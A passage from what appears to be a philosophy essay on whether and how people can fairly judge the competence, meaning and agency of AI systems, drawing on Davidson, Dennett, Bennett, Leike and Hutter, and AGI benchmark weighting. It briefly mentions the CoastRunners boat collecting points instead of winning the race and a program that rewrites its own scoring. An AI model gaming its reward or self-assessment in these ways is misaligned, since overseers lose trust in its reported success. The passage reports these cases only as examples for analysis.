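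Davidson's argument casts doubt on Wittgenstein's claim that we could not understand a talking lion. If nobody could understand anything the lion uttered, it is hard to see why anyone should think it was talking. Wittgenstein may also have underestimated how much people have in common with lions. If a lion made one sound whenever it saw a zebra and another when its cubs wandered off, an interpreter would have considerable evidence of what the sounds meant.

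Language models present a different difficulty because they produce ordinary English without having lived an ordinary human life. Davidson discussed a simpler case in writing about Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. As Cavell's introduction explains, Davidson thought the answers could show that a computer had mastered the grammar of a language, but not that it meant anything. He thought the interpreter would also need to see which things in a shared world cause the computer's responses, and the computer would need a history of dealing with people and objects.

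An interpreter gets more of this evidence from watching an AI agent edit files and run programs than from reading typed answers alone. It is harder to say whether the agent's training amounts to the kind of history Davidson wanted.

Thomas Nagel gives the most direct reply to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He observes that people with what he calls a permanent mental age of nine could never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. He then imagines a species made up entirely of such people. They would have a language, which we might be able to translate into part of our own. Maxwell's equations would still describe their world even if nobody existed who could understand them.

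If one member of this species wondered whether there were truths that none of them could ever grasp, the answer would be yes. Another member would be wrong to reply that the idea of such a truth makes no sense because nobody could translate a statement of it. Nagel then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds. They could truthfully say that some aspects of the world are beyond our understanding, and that would still be true if those beings did not exist.

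Nagel's argument is good against measuring what exists by what people can express, but less effective against Davidson's claim about recognising minds. Nagel's nine-year-olds would agree with ordinary adults about the weather, meals and who was in the room, so they could tell that adults were talking even when they could not follow the conversation. Davidson can accept this, since he allows that translation may fail in places if it succeeds in general. Nagel gives reason to think that some concepts are beyond a judge's reach, but he does not describe a mind with which the judge has nothing in common.

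His example can also apply to judgements of competence. The nine-year-olds could tell that a radio worked without understanding the equations behind it, but they would have no such way to tell a valid proof of Gödel's theorem from a clumsy imitation. They could recognise an expert's skill without sharing all of the expert's concepts, as long as success made a difference they could notice.

### Dennett on goals as real patterns

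The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks less of an interpreter than Davidson does. He calls his method of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and he set it out most fully in a 1987 book of that name. The interpreter treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. A chess player who knows nothing about electronics uses this method when they expect a computer to take an undefended queen.

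To interpret a chess computer, a person needs only the rules of chess and the assumption that the computer will usually choose good moves. There is no need to translate the computer's output. Dennett thinks the same method works for people and animals, and to a small extent for very simple devices such as thermostats.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that goals on this account can be more than a convenient way of talking, because a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by recording every item separately. His example is a row of black and white blocks made up of dots, with varying amounts of random noise added. When the noise affects only one dot in a hundred, briefly describing the blocks and listing the exceptions takes much less room than recording every dot. At 50 per cent noise, the list of exceptions is so long that the description saves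 nothing. Yudkowsky uses a similar test to stop a judge from seeing a purpose in random coin flips.

Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could calculate every cell's next state without error, but this would take an enormous amount of work. An observer who recognised that the cells were playing chess could predict the next move far more quickly, but might sometimes be wrong. Someone who had never heard of chess could see every cell and not recognise the game, and so could not use this quicker method.

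Dennett holds that the computer's goal of winning is a fact about the pattern in its behaviour, whether or not anyone notices it. He thinks people can find that goal only by assuming that the computer acts sensibly in pursuit of one. The boat in CoastRunners is a simpler case. A viewer can predict roughly where it will turn next by supposing that it is trying to collect points, but will predict its movements badly by supposing that it is trying to win the race. The viewer needs the concepts of a target and a point, and has to assume that the boat will tend to choose effective means.

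This assumption again raises the risk that an interpreter will make a system look competent by choosing a flattering goal. The interpreter can again guard against this by predicting behaviour that has not yet happened. Even a poor chess player protects the king often enough for predictions based on chess to beat guesswork, so an interpreter can discover that the player is weak. If a player moved almost at random, the interpreter would find no pattern and could not tell whether the player was hopeless at chess or not playing it.

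Dennett accepts that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour. Each could make successful predictions while dismissing different movements as noise or mistakes, and Dennett does not think there must be a further fact about which of them has found the true goal. If so, there may sometimes be no single answer to how competent a system is at what it is trying to do, because the interpreters may disagree about whether an action is a mistake or a success.

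### Cappelen and Dever's attempt to remove the human parts

Dennett's method leaves open what, if anything, a system's words and outputs mean. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that philosophers' theories of meaning are biased because they were developed by studying only humans. Humans have mouths and ears, a particular evolutionary history and particular ways of pointing things out to each other, but a being without any of these might still be able to mean something.

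Their remedy, which they call anthropocentric abstraction, is to take a theory that works for people and remove the details that apply only to people. The theory would still exclude machines for irrelevant reasons if a theorist removed too few details, but removing too many would leave only the claim that meaning has something to do with the environment.

They start from externalist theories, according to which what someone's words are about depends partly on that person's surroundings and history. They compare meaning to the value of money. Nobody could learn what makes a coin valuable by examining its atoms, because its value depends on how people use it. For the same reason, they do not expect the calculations inside a neural network to reveal what its outputs mean.

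Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that classifies a mortgage applicant called Lucie as high risk. To explain why its output means "high risk", they adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone names a thing and other people then use the name, intending to refer to the same thing. SmartCredit has never named anything and has no such intentions. But its programmers trained it on cases that people had already labelled as high or low risk, and adjusted it according to how well its outputs matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training connects the output to high risk roughly as naming connects a name to its bearer.

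This does not require SmartCredit to share people's way of life, or even to agree with them about much. Cappelen and Dever also depart from the form of charity in which an interpreter attributes as many true beliefs as possible to a speaker. They use an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which Alex believes he can read character from faces. Alex looks at Bea and says that she has three traits, none of which she has. A woman in New Zealand whom he has never met has all three. An interpreter trying to maximise Alex's true beliefs would take his word "she" to refer to the stranger. Williamson concludes that interpreters should try to maximise knowledge instead. Alex can see Bea in front of him, so this principle gives the obvious answer that he is talking about her.

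Cappelen and Dever change this principle to favour the theory of meaning that gives the interpreter the most knowledge, because people attribute meanings to AI outputs in order to learn from them. They acknowledge that AI systems with interests of their own might prefer a different principle. They therefore rely on the human point of view to choose between theories, even though they have removed it from their account of how a system comes to mean something. This does little harm with a credit scorer that people built to inform them. With a system whose goals are unknown, it could lead people to choose the interpretation most useful to them over a more accurate one.

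Cappelen and Dever also describe a case in which interpretation affects a judgement of competence. A bank trains a program to predict which borrowers will fail to repay their loans. It later retrains the program to reduce the money lost, so that a mistake about a large loan counts for more than one about a small loan. The new program makes more mistakes about who will repay, but the bank's profits rise. The program has become less accurate if its "yes" still means "this borrower will repay", but it may not be making more mistakes if "yes" now means "this borrower will not cost us much".

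The bank then lets the program experiment freely and tells it only how the bank is doing overall. Profits rise again, but nobody knows what the program is looking for in an application. Answering that it looks for loans that improve the bank's finances would not help much. If a human adviser gave that answer, the manager would feel that the adviser was hiding something, because it explains why the adviser uses a rule but not what the rule is. Cappelen and Dever then imagine a program that can also change how it scores itself, which would make its rule even harder to identify.

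They raise a similar problem about a program that detects stop signs in photographs. The program may be responding to some complicated property of the image, which they call S, that appeared alongside stop signs in the training photographs and that perhaps no person could grasp. Researchers can make such a program change its answer by altering a photograph slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to see. The changed answers are mistakes if the program is detecting stop signs, but they may all be correct if it is detecting S.

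### Bennett on shared compulsions

Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, is less hopeful about understanding minds unlike our own. He suggests that an organism's surroundings, senses, body and compulsions, such as hunger and pain, together define its task. Living as a typical human is one such task. The organism develops what he calls a solution, roughly a general statement of which situations are better or worse, and uses it to form plans.

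An agent interprets another's behaviour by assuming that the other has a similar solution and asking which smaller goal would explain what it is doing. Two agents can therefore communicate only if their solutions are approximately the same, which requires similar experiences that matter to them in similar ways. Otherwise, one agent's behaviour might look insane or mindless to the other. It might also go unnoticed, because an agent's solution determines what it pays attention to.

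Bennett also argues that a fully compressed message looks like random noise to anyone without the right decoder, because compression removes every pattern that could be used to shorten it. He suggests this could explain the Fermi paradox, the contradiction between the apparent likelihood of alien life and the lack of any sign of it. He expects a highly intelligent AI system to represent the world in a very compressed form, since compressed representations tend to predict better, and he thinks this could make its reasons equally hard to interpret. To remain understandable, such a system might need human-like senses and compulsions, and perhaps deliberate limits on its thinking.

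In this short theoretical paper, Bennett reports no experiment that tests either argument. His claim about compulsions probably holds better for easy conversation than for understanding in general. Honeybees live very differently from people, but the biologist Karl von Frisch compared their waggle dances with the places they visited and worked out that bees use the dance to tell each other the direction and distance of food. Bennett allows that an observer might learn something about a signal from such correlations without understanding it.

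The argument from compression does not distinguish compressed files, which look like noise, from compressed explanations, which can be easy to understand. Newton's laws compress a vast number of observations of the planets, and people find the laws much easier to understand than the observations. Bennett compares good generalisation to drawing a straight line between two points when infinitely many more complicated curves would also fit. The straight line is the most compressed of these and the easiest for a person to follow. Compression alone does not make a system's reasons hard to understand, though they may be hard to understand because people lack the concepts in which the system represents them.

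A system that compresses its internal records still has to act in the world. If it builds a bridge, people can see whether the bridge stands, even if they cannot follow the calculations behind it.

### Interpreting a mind and recognising a skill

Davidson never claimed that people can recognise skill only in creatures they can interpret. According to Cavell, he carefully distinguished thought from the many abilities that creatures use to get around and tell things apart. A dog can find its way home whether or not it has beliefs about the route. Davidson also allowed that a computer system might represent ends and strategies even if nobody could interpret it as having them.

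His argument therefore leaves people free to judge a system against a goal they choose. Someone can count how often a program wins at chess. The bank can count unpaid loans and add up its losses without deciding what its program means by "yes". Legg and Hutter's formula needs no interpretation either.

Interpretation matters more when the skill being judged is verbal. To judge whether a system has given a good argument, a person has to know what its words mean, and Davidson has a strong case that this requires a good deal of agreement with the system. A person could instead check how well the system's advice works, but this would test the advice and might reveal little about the reasoning behind it.

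Judging a system by its own goal also requires some interpretation. The bank cannot tell by counting whether a small unpaid loan is a mistake by the standard of its program's goal. But Dennett's account suggests that an interpreter needs little more than the assumption that the system tends to choose effective means and the ability to notice when it achieves the same thing again. Neither requires sharing the system's final goal. Davidson's argument gives no good reason to doubt that people can fairly judge competence at goals they merely dislike or find pointless.

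Charity can mislead an interpreter when people cannot express a program's goal. If the goal is to sort photographs by property S, a charitable interpreter will look for the human concept that makes most of the program's answers correct, and may settle on "stop sign". Every photograph that has S but no stop sign, or a stop sign but not S, will then look like an error. Charity would produce anthropocentric bias here, because the interpreter would mistake skill at detecting S for a lack of skill at detecting stop signs.

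An interpreter might also find no pattern. If Couto's reading of Davidson is right, this would not show that the system had no goal or was bad at achieving it, so a fair judge should not call it incompetent. The judge would also have no reason to credit it with a hidden skill, because a malfunctioning system could look the same.

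## The view that every measure of intelligence depends on a chosen frame

An interpreter who finds no pattern in a system's behaviour may be recording the wrong things. For example, someone who writes down only the moves of a chess game will miss any signals a player sends to a friend by how she holds the pieces. Several researchers think every measure of intelligence has a similar problem, because a score holds only within a chosen frame made up of a reference machine, a level of description, and a set of weighted tasks.

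This view still allows people to judge particular skills. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess regardless of which reference machine one chooses. Problems arise when people combine many such results into a judgment of general intelligence, or when nobody can tell what a system is doing well at.

### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe. The program's length depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for a board game can describe that game in one word, while another language might need several pages. In the formula, the reference machine determines the language. This machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run.

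For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. One machine can run another's programs using a fixed translation program, called a compiler, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions on the two machines never differ by more than a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when someone uses short programs to predict a sequence of bits, changing the machine also alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, which stops mattering if the sequence is long enough.

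A constant matters much more in an intelligence score, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million, and even three bits can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the alternating environment took 3 bits to describe and the board game took 6, and the generalist beat the specialist by 0.105 to 0.028. With the same two agents, on a machine that needs 6 bits for the alternating environment and 3 for the board game, the specialist wins by 0.127 to 0.05.

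Leike and Hutter asked how bad this could get for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight according to the length of its program, then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, provided the score uses the same machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter proved that on a badly chosen machine AIXI can behave almost as foolishly as anyone likes. Their main construction works as follows:

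1. Pick any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule. If the agent ever disobeys, its reward drops to zero and stays there for ever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. AIXI then gives it a great deal of weight from the start.
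4. AIXI works out that disobedience would almost certainly ruin it, so it obeys.
5. While AIXI obeys, everything it observes fits the threatening environment exactly as well as it fits the normal ones. AIXI therefore never gets any evidence against the threat.

The proof includes a threshold that can be as small as one likes. Suppose it is 0.01, on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1. AIXI then gives the threatening environment a weight of about 99 per cent, so its expected reward for disobeying is at most 0.0099. If its expected reward for doing nothing is 0.02, it does nothing, even if a normal environment would have given an active agent a reward of almost 1. In another example, the rule predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, so AIXI does worse than random guessing by following it.

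The constant gives so little protection here because acting differs from predicting. A forecaster who expects rain finds out the next day whether it rained, but an agent that never disobeys doesn't learn what would have happened if it had.

Leike and Hutter conclude that building AIXI with one machine and scoring it with another can bring its intelligence score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing only the measure can also lower AIXI's score. If the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment that forever punishes any agent whose first action matches AIXI's and rewards any agent that starts differently, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other agents score close to 1. For any rule that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the top. If only a fixed number of steps count, some machine even gives every agent the same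 score, because it scrambles their actions so that they make no difference to what happens.

One objection is that nobody would choose such machines except to prove a theorem. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They note that Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but found that no stable ranking exists. We could accept only machines that need a short compiler to or from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. A loose limit on compiler length would also exclude few machines. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, the machine that makes AIXI obey needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

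The theorems show that Legg and Hutter's formula does not settle a ranking by itself, but they leave open whether some machines are more reasonable choices than others. If the same agent always came first in rough scores computed with several ordinary programming languages, that would be good evidence that its lead did not come from a quirk of one language. But people designed those languages and gave them short commands for things people often want to do. A measure that uses them may therefore favour tasks that people find natural, even though nobody picked the tasks.

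### The level of description

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that AIXI's trouble is one case of a wider mistake, which he calls computational dualism. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that an immaterial mind controls the body through a gland in the brain. Bennett thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they treat a program as a mind that acts on the world through a computer. He writes f₁ for the program, f₂ for whatever interprets it and f₃ for the world in which it succeeds or fails. Success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so nobody can say how good f₁ is by itself. For example, if a mechanic swaps two cables in a robot, a program that used to steer it round obstacles will steer it into them.

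The people who judge a system are also part of f₃. Bennett (2025) observes in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that if he builds an AI for some purpose, he decides whether it has fulfilled that purpose, so he is part of its environment.

Bennett's alternative describes program, computer and world together. It uses these definitions, which *Computational Dualism* gives in the language of sets:

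- A **state** is one way the whole environment can be. Bennett assumes nothing about what is inside it.
- A **declarative program** is a set of states. It is true in those states and false in all others, so it works like a fact that may or may not hold.
- A **vocabulary** is a set of declarative programs, normally a finite one. It defines an abstraction layer, which Bennett compares to a window onto part of the environment. All the facts about one particular computer would make such a layer.
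- A **statement** is a selection from the vocabulary whose members can all be true at once. Adding further compatible facts to a statement, or none, gives a **completion** of it.
- A **task** is a set of inputs together with a set of correct outputs. The inputs are statements and the outputs are completions of them. Which outputs count as correct is arbitrary.
- A **policy** is a statement that limits how a system completes its inputs. It is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs.

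Each of Bennett's tasks therefore belongs to a vocabulary, and no task can depend on the difference between two states that its vocabulary does not distinguish.

An invented example, not Bennett's, shows how this can affect a judgement of competence. A world has four states, numbered 1 to 4, and a system's goal is to avoid states 3 and 4. At every step, the system picks state 1 or state 2 at random, with equal chances, so it always succeeds. One observer can tell all four states apart, while another can tell only odd from even.

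| | Record of an observer who can tell all four states apart | Record of an observer who can tell only odd from even |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 1 and 2 about half the time each, never 3 or 4 | odd and even about half the time each |
| Aimless wandering over all four states | each state about a quarter of the time | odd and even about half the time each |

After 20 steps, the observer who can tell all four states apart has strong evidence of skill. Aimless wandering would avoid states 3 and 4 for that long only about once in a million attempts, so the system scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power. The other observer sees only odds and evens, in a sequence that looks like coin tosses. This observer cannot detect the system's perfect success, however long they watch, because the system and aimless wandering produce every possible sequence of odds and evens with exactly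 the same probability.

In Bennett's terms, the observer's vocabulary has two declarative programs: "odd", which is true in states 1 and 3, and "even", which is true in states 2 and 4. They are never true together, so the only statements are "odd", "even" and the empty statement, which rules nothing out. None of these is true in exactly states 1 and 2, so this observer cannot express the goal, although a person who can number the four states can.

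The same observer would be impressed by a system that wandered between states 1 and 3, since its state would always be odd. Both systems always stay within half of the available states, yet the observer would call one purposeful and the other aimless. A completely impartial observer would make the same mistake, because it doesn't come from disliking the goal.

The example assumes that nothing else reveals the difference. If entering state 3 or 4 set off an alarm, even this observer might wonder why the alarm never rang. Real states usually have effects, so people can often detect a distinction indirectly before they understand it. In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) nevertheless suggests that other kinds of intelligence that people cannot perceive could be everywhere, because human abstraction layers give people no means of picking them out. The four-state world shows that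 something like this is possible in principle, but it gives no reason to think it is happening.

### Bennett's attempt at an objective measure

Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. He does not conclude that all measures of it are subjective, and he claims to have found the best way to generalise. Several policies usually fit the examples a learner has seen. AIXI favours the simplest explanation, whereas Bennett would choose the weakest policy, meaning the one with the most completions. Suppose a club admits three guests, all wearing red silk ties. "Guests must wear a tie" and "guests must wear a red silk tie" both fit, but the first is weaker because it rules out less.

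Bennett prefers weakness to simplicity because simplicity depends on the vocabulary. Bennett (2024) proves in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that if the vocabulary contains every possible declarative program, every policy has an equivalent made of a single program. The four-state world has 16 declarative programs, one for each set of states. One of these is true in exactly states 1 and 2, so "stay in 1 or 2" is as short as "stay odd". Policies can differ in simplicity only when the vocabulary omits some programs.

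Bennett reports experiments on binary arithmetic in which choosing weak policies over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. His thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, instead presents these figures as the ratio of one rate to the other, which would make the smallest improvement only 10 per cent. Either way, the experiments support weakness as a learning rule for tasks of that kind, but they do not establish whether it gives a measure that holds for every judge.

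*Computational Dualism* claims that choosing the weakest policy is optimal only within a fixed abstraction layer. The paper also assumes that every task in that layer is equally likely. Bennett argues that the environment does not favor any goal over another, so any other assumption would bring in a value judgement.

But weighting every task equally is still a choice of weighting. An environment without preferences may present some tasks far more often than others, just as water collects at the bottom of a hill without anyone directing it there. The weighting also depends on the observer's vocabulary. The observer who sees only odd and even can't describe the task of staying in states 1 and 2, so that task is given no probability. If the observer learned one more distinction, there would be new tasks and every old one would become less likely.

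Bennett calls one vocabulary more useful for a task than another if it leaves more room for weak policies that are still correct, and he shows that the vocabulary containing every declarative program does best. This gives an upper bound on intelligence that does not depend on a choice of layer. The bound describes an agent that can draw every distinction, and he acknowledges that no real system could reach it, since people can only build systems with finite vocabularies. Someone comparing two actual systems still has to choose a layer.

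Bennett's 2025 survey offers a more promising idea, that one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and others too. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, because the first system would come out ahead under any weights. But it rarely applies. A chess program and a dog, for example, can each do things the other cannot.

Leike and Hutter also proved a theorem suggesting that Bennett's comparison would never apply if every possible task counted. In their framework, no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some, because wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one of them from then on and gives the other nothing. Bennett's framework is different, but he lets any outputs count as correct, so similar contrived tasks seem to be available. His comparison becomes useful once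 someone has decided which tasks are contrived and excluded them.

### Whether anything is an agent apart from a frame

All these measures assume that there is a system doing something. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether this is so also depends on a frame. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They take four conditions that other researchers have proposed for agency and argue that applying any of them requires a further choice.

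The first condition is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some purposes the stick is part of the person feeling their way along, and for others it is an object in their hand. The boundary between a language model and its harness is uncertain for much the same reason.

To be an agent, a system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. But formal methods for finding the source start from a list of variables, and with a different list they can fail to identify an agent in the same system.

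Next, the system must have a goal. A working thermostat seems to have one. But people could also describe a broken thermostat that always gives the same output as wanting that output, or a rock as wanting to roll downhill. So they need a principle for deciding which of these goals are meaningful.

Finally, the system must adapt. If a program always gives the same answer to the same question, one observer may call it adaptive because its answers vary with the questions, while another may call it fixed because its rule never changes.

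Abel and colleagues conclude that agency exists only relative to a reference frame made up of these choices, which they call arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame and what their conclusion implies for intelligence.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It proposes classifying systems by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest of three classes. That might well narrow the disagreement, although someone would still have to decide where the system ends before examining how it processes information. *Agency in Physics* (2020) accepts that agency is a property of the observer's perspective. On its account,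 calling something an agent means leaving out some of the physical links between it and everything else. For example, a gas can be compressed by a person pushing a piston or by wind driving a mass of air down a mountain. A physicist who says that "an agent" compressed the gas has simply chosen not to trace the causes any further back.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that people have to choose a frame, but calling that choice "arbitrary" seems too strong. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what people can predict from gravity, whereas knowing that a thermostat is keeping the room at 20 degrees lets even someone who knows nothing about its wiring predict that the heating will come on if a window is opened in winter. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power, following Dennett, as one possible principle for choosing frames. It would give different observers the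 same reason to treat the thermostat, but not the rock, as an agent, provided they could all notice the temperature. It would not help the observer in the four-state world, for whom no theory about the system's goal predicts anything better than chance.

### The choice and weighting of tasks

Judges who agree on a level of description still have to decide which tasks to include in a measure of intelligence and how much each should count. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that nobody can do this without bias. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, much as Legg and Hutter do. But they see no correct way to sort all the possible goals and environments into types and weigh them against each other. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, they argue, another model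 that is about as plausible will always give it a very different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that people are not used to, with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others. The words describe how similar a system is to the people judging it, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel chose them partly so that nobody would mistake similarity for quality.

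People seem generally capable partly because they compare themselves with others on tasks that suit them. Almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and people cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that blaming a language model for failing in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for performing poorly in the sea.

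They apply this to image classifiers that confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Such a mistake shows a blind spot, but finding out how large it is takes a wider range of tests. Critics often treat the mistake as proof that the classifier understands nothing, because no person would make it. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a high IQ test score is weak evidence of what an AI system can do elsewhere, even if such scores correlate with other abilities in people.

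Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no weighting is neutral, but the choice of weighting does not always matter. If one system outperforms the others on nearly every task, most weightings will rank it first. They allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Evaluators can check how strongly abilities correlate across the systems they want to compare.

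*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a measure of artificial general intelligence can depend on the weighting of its parts. It defines such intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The measure has ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, and each counts for 10 per cent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

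Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the scores lets a system offset a complete failure in one domain by excelling in another. GPT-5's ten scores total 58 per cent, and Fourati combined the same scores in other ways.

| How the ten scores combine | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
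| Average that mildly penalises weak domains (exponent 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure, which averages over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

The same test results put GPT-5 more than halfway to general intelligence, a quarter of the way, or at zero, depending on the measure chosen. GPT-4 never scores higher than GPT-5, so the choice affects the size of the gap between them more than their order.

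Even the 16 per cent depends on a small technical decision. Multiplying ten scores together gives zero if one of them is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used one billionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 8 per cent. In support of his own measure, he points out that its result of 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. But this only shows that his measure roughly agrees with another one, which also depends on someone's choice of puzzles.

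The choice of domains matters as much as the arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs, and specialised knowledge valuable mainly at work. They include knowing who the president of the United States is, keeping up a natural-sounding conversation and moving a mouse pointer quickly. A system that could find its way by echolocation would get no credit for it. They say they used humans as their model because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would dispute this, because they think apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though apes are bad at spelling.

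Taking the domains from an existing theory has some merit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ten domains were set before anyone tested a system on them, so nobody can quietly drop the ones on which it does badly. The paper distinguishes the choice of domains from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and how to weight them, which did not come from the theory of human abilities.

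Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that values enter every definition of this kind because intelligence is a thick concept, which is the philosophical term for a concept that both describes something and evaluates it. Health is another example. Someone who calls behaviour intelligent is describing it and also saying that it is in some way good.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgments throughout the field. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, so unpaid work counts for less. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee, while other definitions leave out physical tasks. Most tests examine one system working alone, although people solve many of their hardest problems together. The researchers argue that counting only skill at achieving goals also involves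 values, because someone could instead count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They suspect that the usual definition encourages developers to build machines that never question their instructions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state these values openly and to give more people a say in choosing them. They do not regard the values as flaws. Their argument therefore counts more against definitions that claim to be neutral than against measurement itself. For example, a person who thinks Wozniak's test is silly can still see whether the machine made the coffee.

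### Whether a relative measure can be objective

Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and about 105 relative to the ground. Neither figure is the passenger's real speed, but people do not treat speed as a matter of opinion, because once they agree on a frame, they can settle disagreements by measuring. Someone who believes that competence is a matter of fact can argue that if evaluators state the reference machine, the level of description, the tasks and the weights, a system's intelligence score in that frame is as objective as a speed.

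A verdict can depend on a chosen frame without being subjective. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure does not depend on whether the marker likes the model. The verdict can be fair even though somebody's values influenced the choice of tests, as long as people with other values would have to report the same score in the same frame.

A frame can be stated explicitly and still not be worth using. On one of Leike and Hutter's machines, it is an objective fact that doing nothing is almost the most intelligent thing an agent can do. There also has to be a reason for choosing the frame, such as what a hospital needs from a diagnostic program. People who disapprove of a system can look for a frame in which it does badly. This is harder if they have to choose the frame before they see the results, or show that the ranking holds under reasonable changes to the frame.

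Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that shared standards remain mere conventions. They discuss *Levels of AGI*, a framework meant to provide a common language for comparing systems. It leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, and rejects a rival definition partly because that definition might encourage dangerous behaviour. Once institutions organise their work and money around a standard, people tend to forget that someone chose it. This doesn't happen with velocity, because few people have a stake in whether a speed is relative to the train or the ground.

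The comparison with velocity is also weak because anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert one figure into the other by addition, while measures of intelligence can only sometimes be converted. Hendrycks and colleagues published a separate score for each domain, so Fourati could apply his own rule without testing GPT-5 again, and a reader who cares only about reasoning can ignore the other scores. But no calculation can recover a distinction that nobody recorded. For example, a list showing only whether each state was odd or even can't be used to work out how often the system entered state 3.

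The observer who made that list can still accurately judge that the system comes up odd about as often as chance would predict. Anyone limited to the same distinction would have to agree. But the observer cannot state the frame as fully as the reply requires, because that would mean saying which differences the list leaves out.

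## The view that human-centred bias can be corrected

Researchers who study animal minds have several times judged a species incapable of something, then noticed that their test suited human bodies and senses better than the animal's, and changed the test. Millière and Rathkopf think people who evaluate AI systems can correct themselves in much the same way.

### What animal researchers learned

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that people should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony, who liked to push his head through the railings, lift the latch by chance one day and only gradually learn to do it directly. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded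 that the dog understood latches.

The canon protects researchers against anthropomorphism. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that many of them had made the opposite error, which he called anthropodenial, by refusing in advance to accept that animals share human traits. He argued that because chimpanzees and people are so closely related, similar mental processes are often the simplest explanation when they behave alike. This argument does not apply to language models, which share no ancestor with us and may produce human-like text because they learned from human text. Crediting them with a capacity therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

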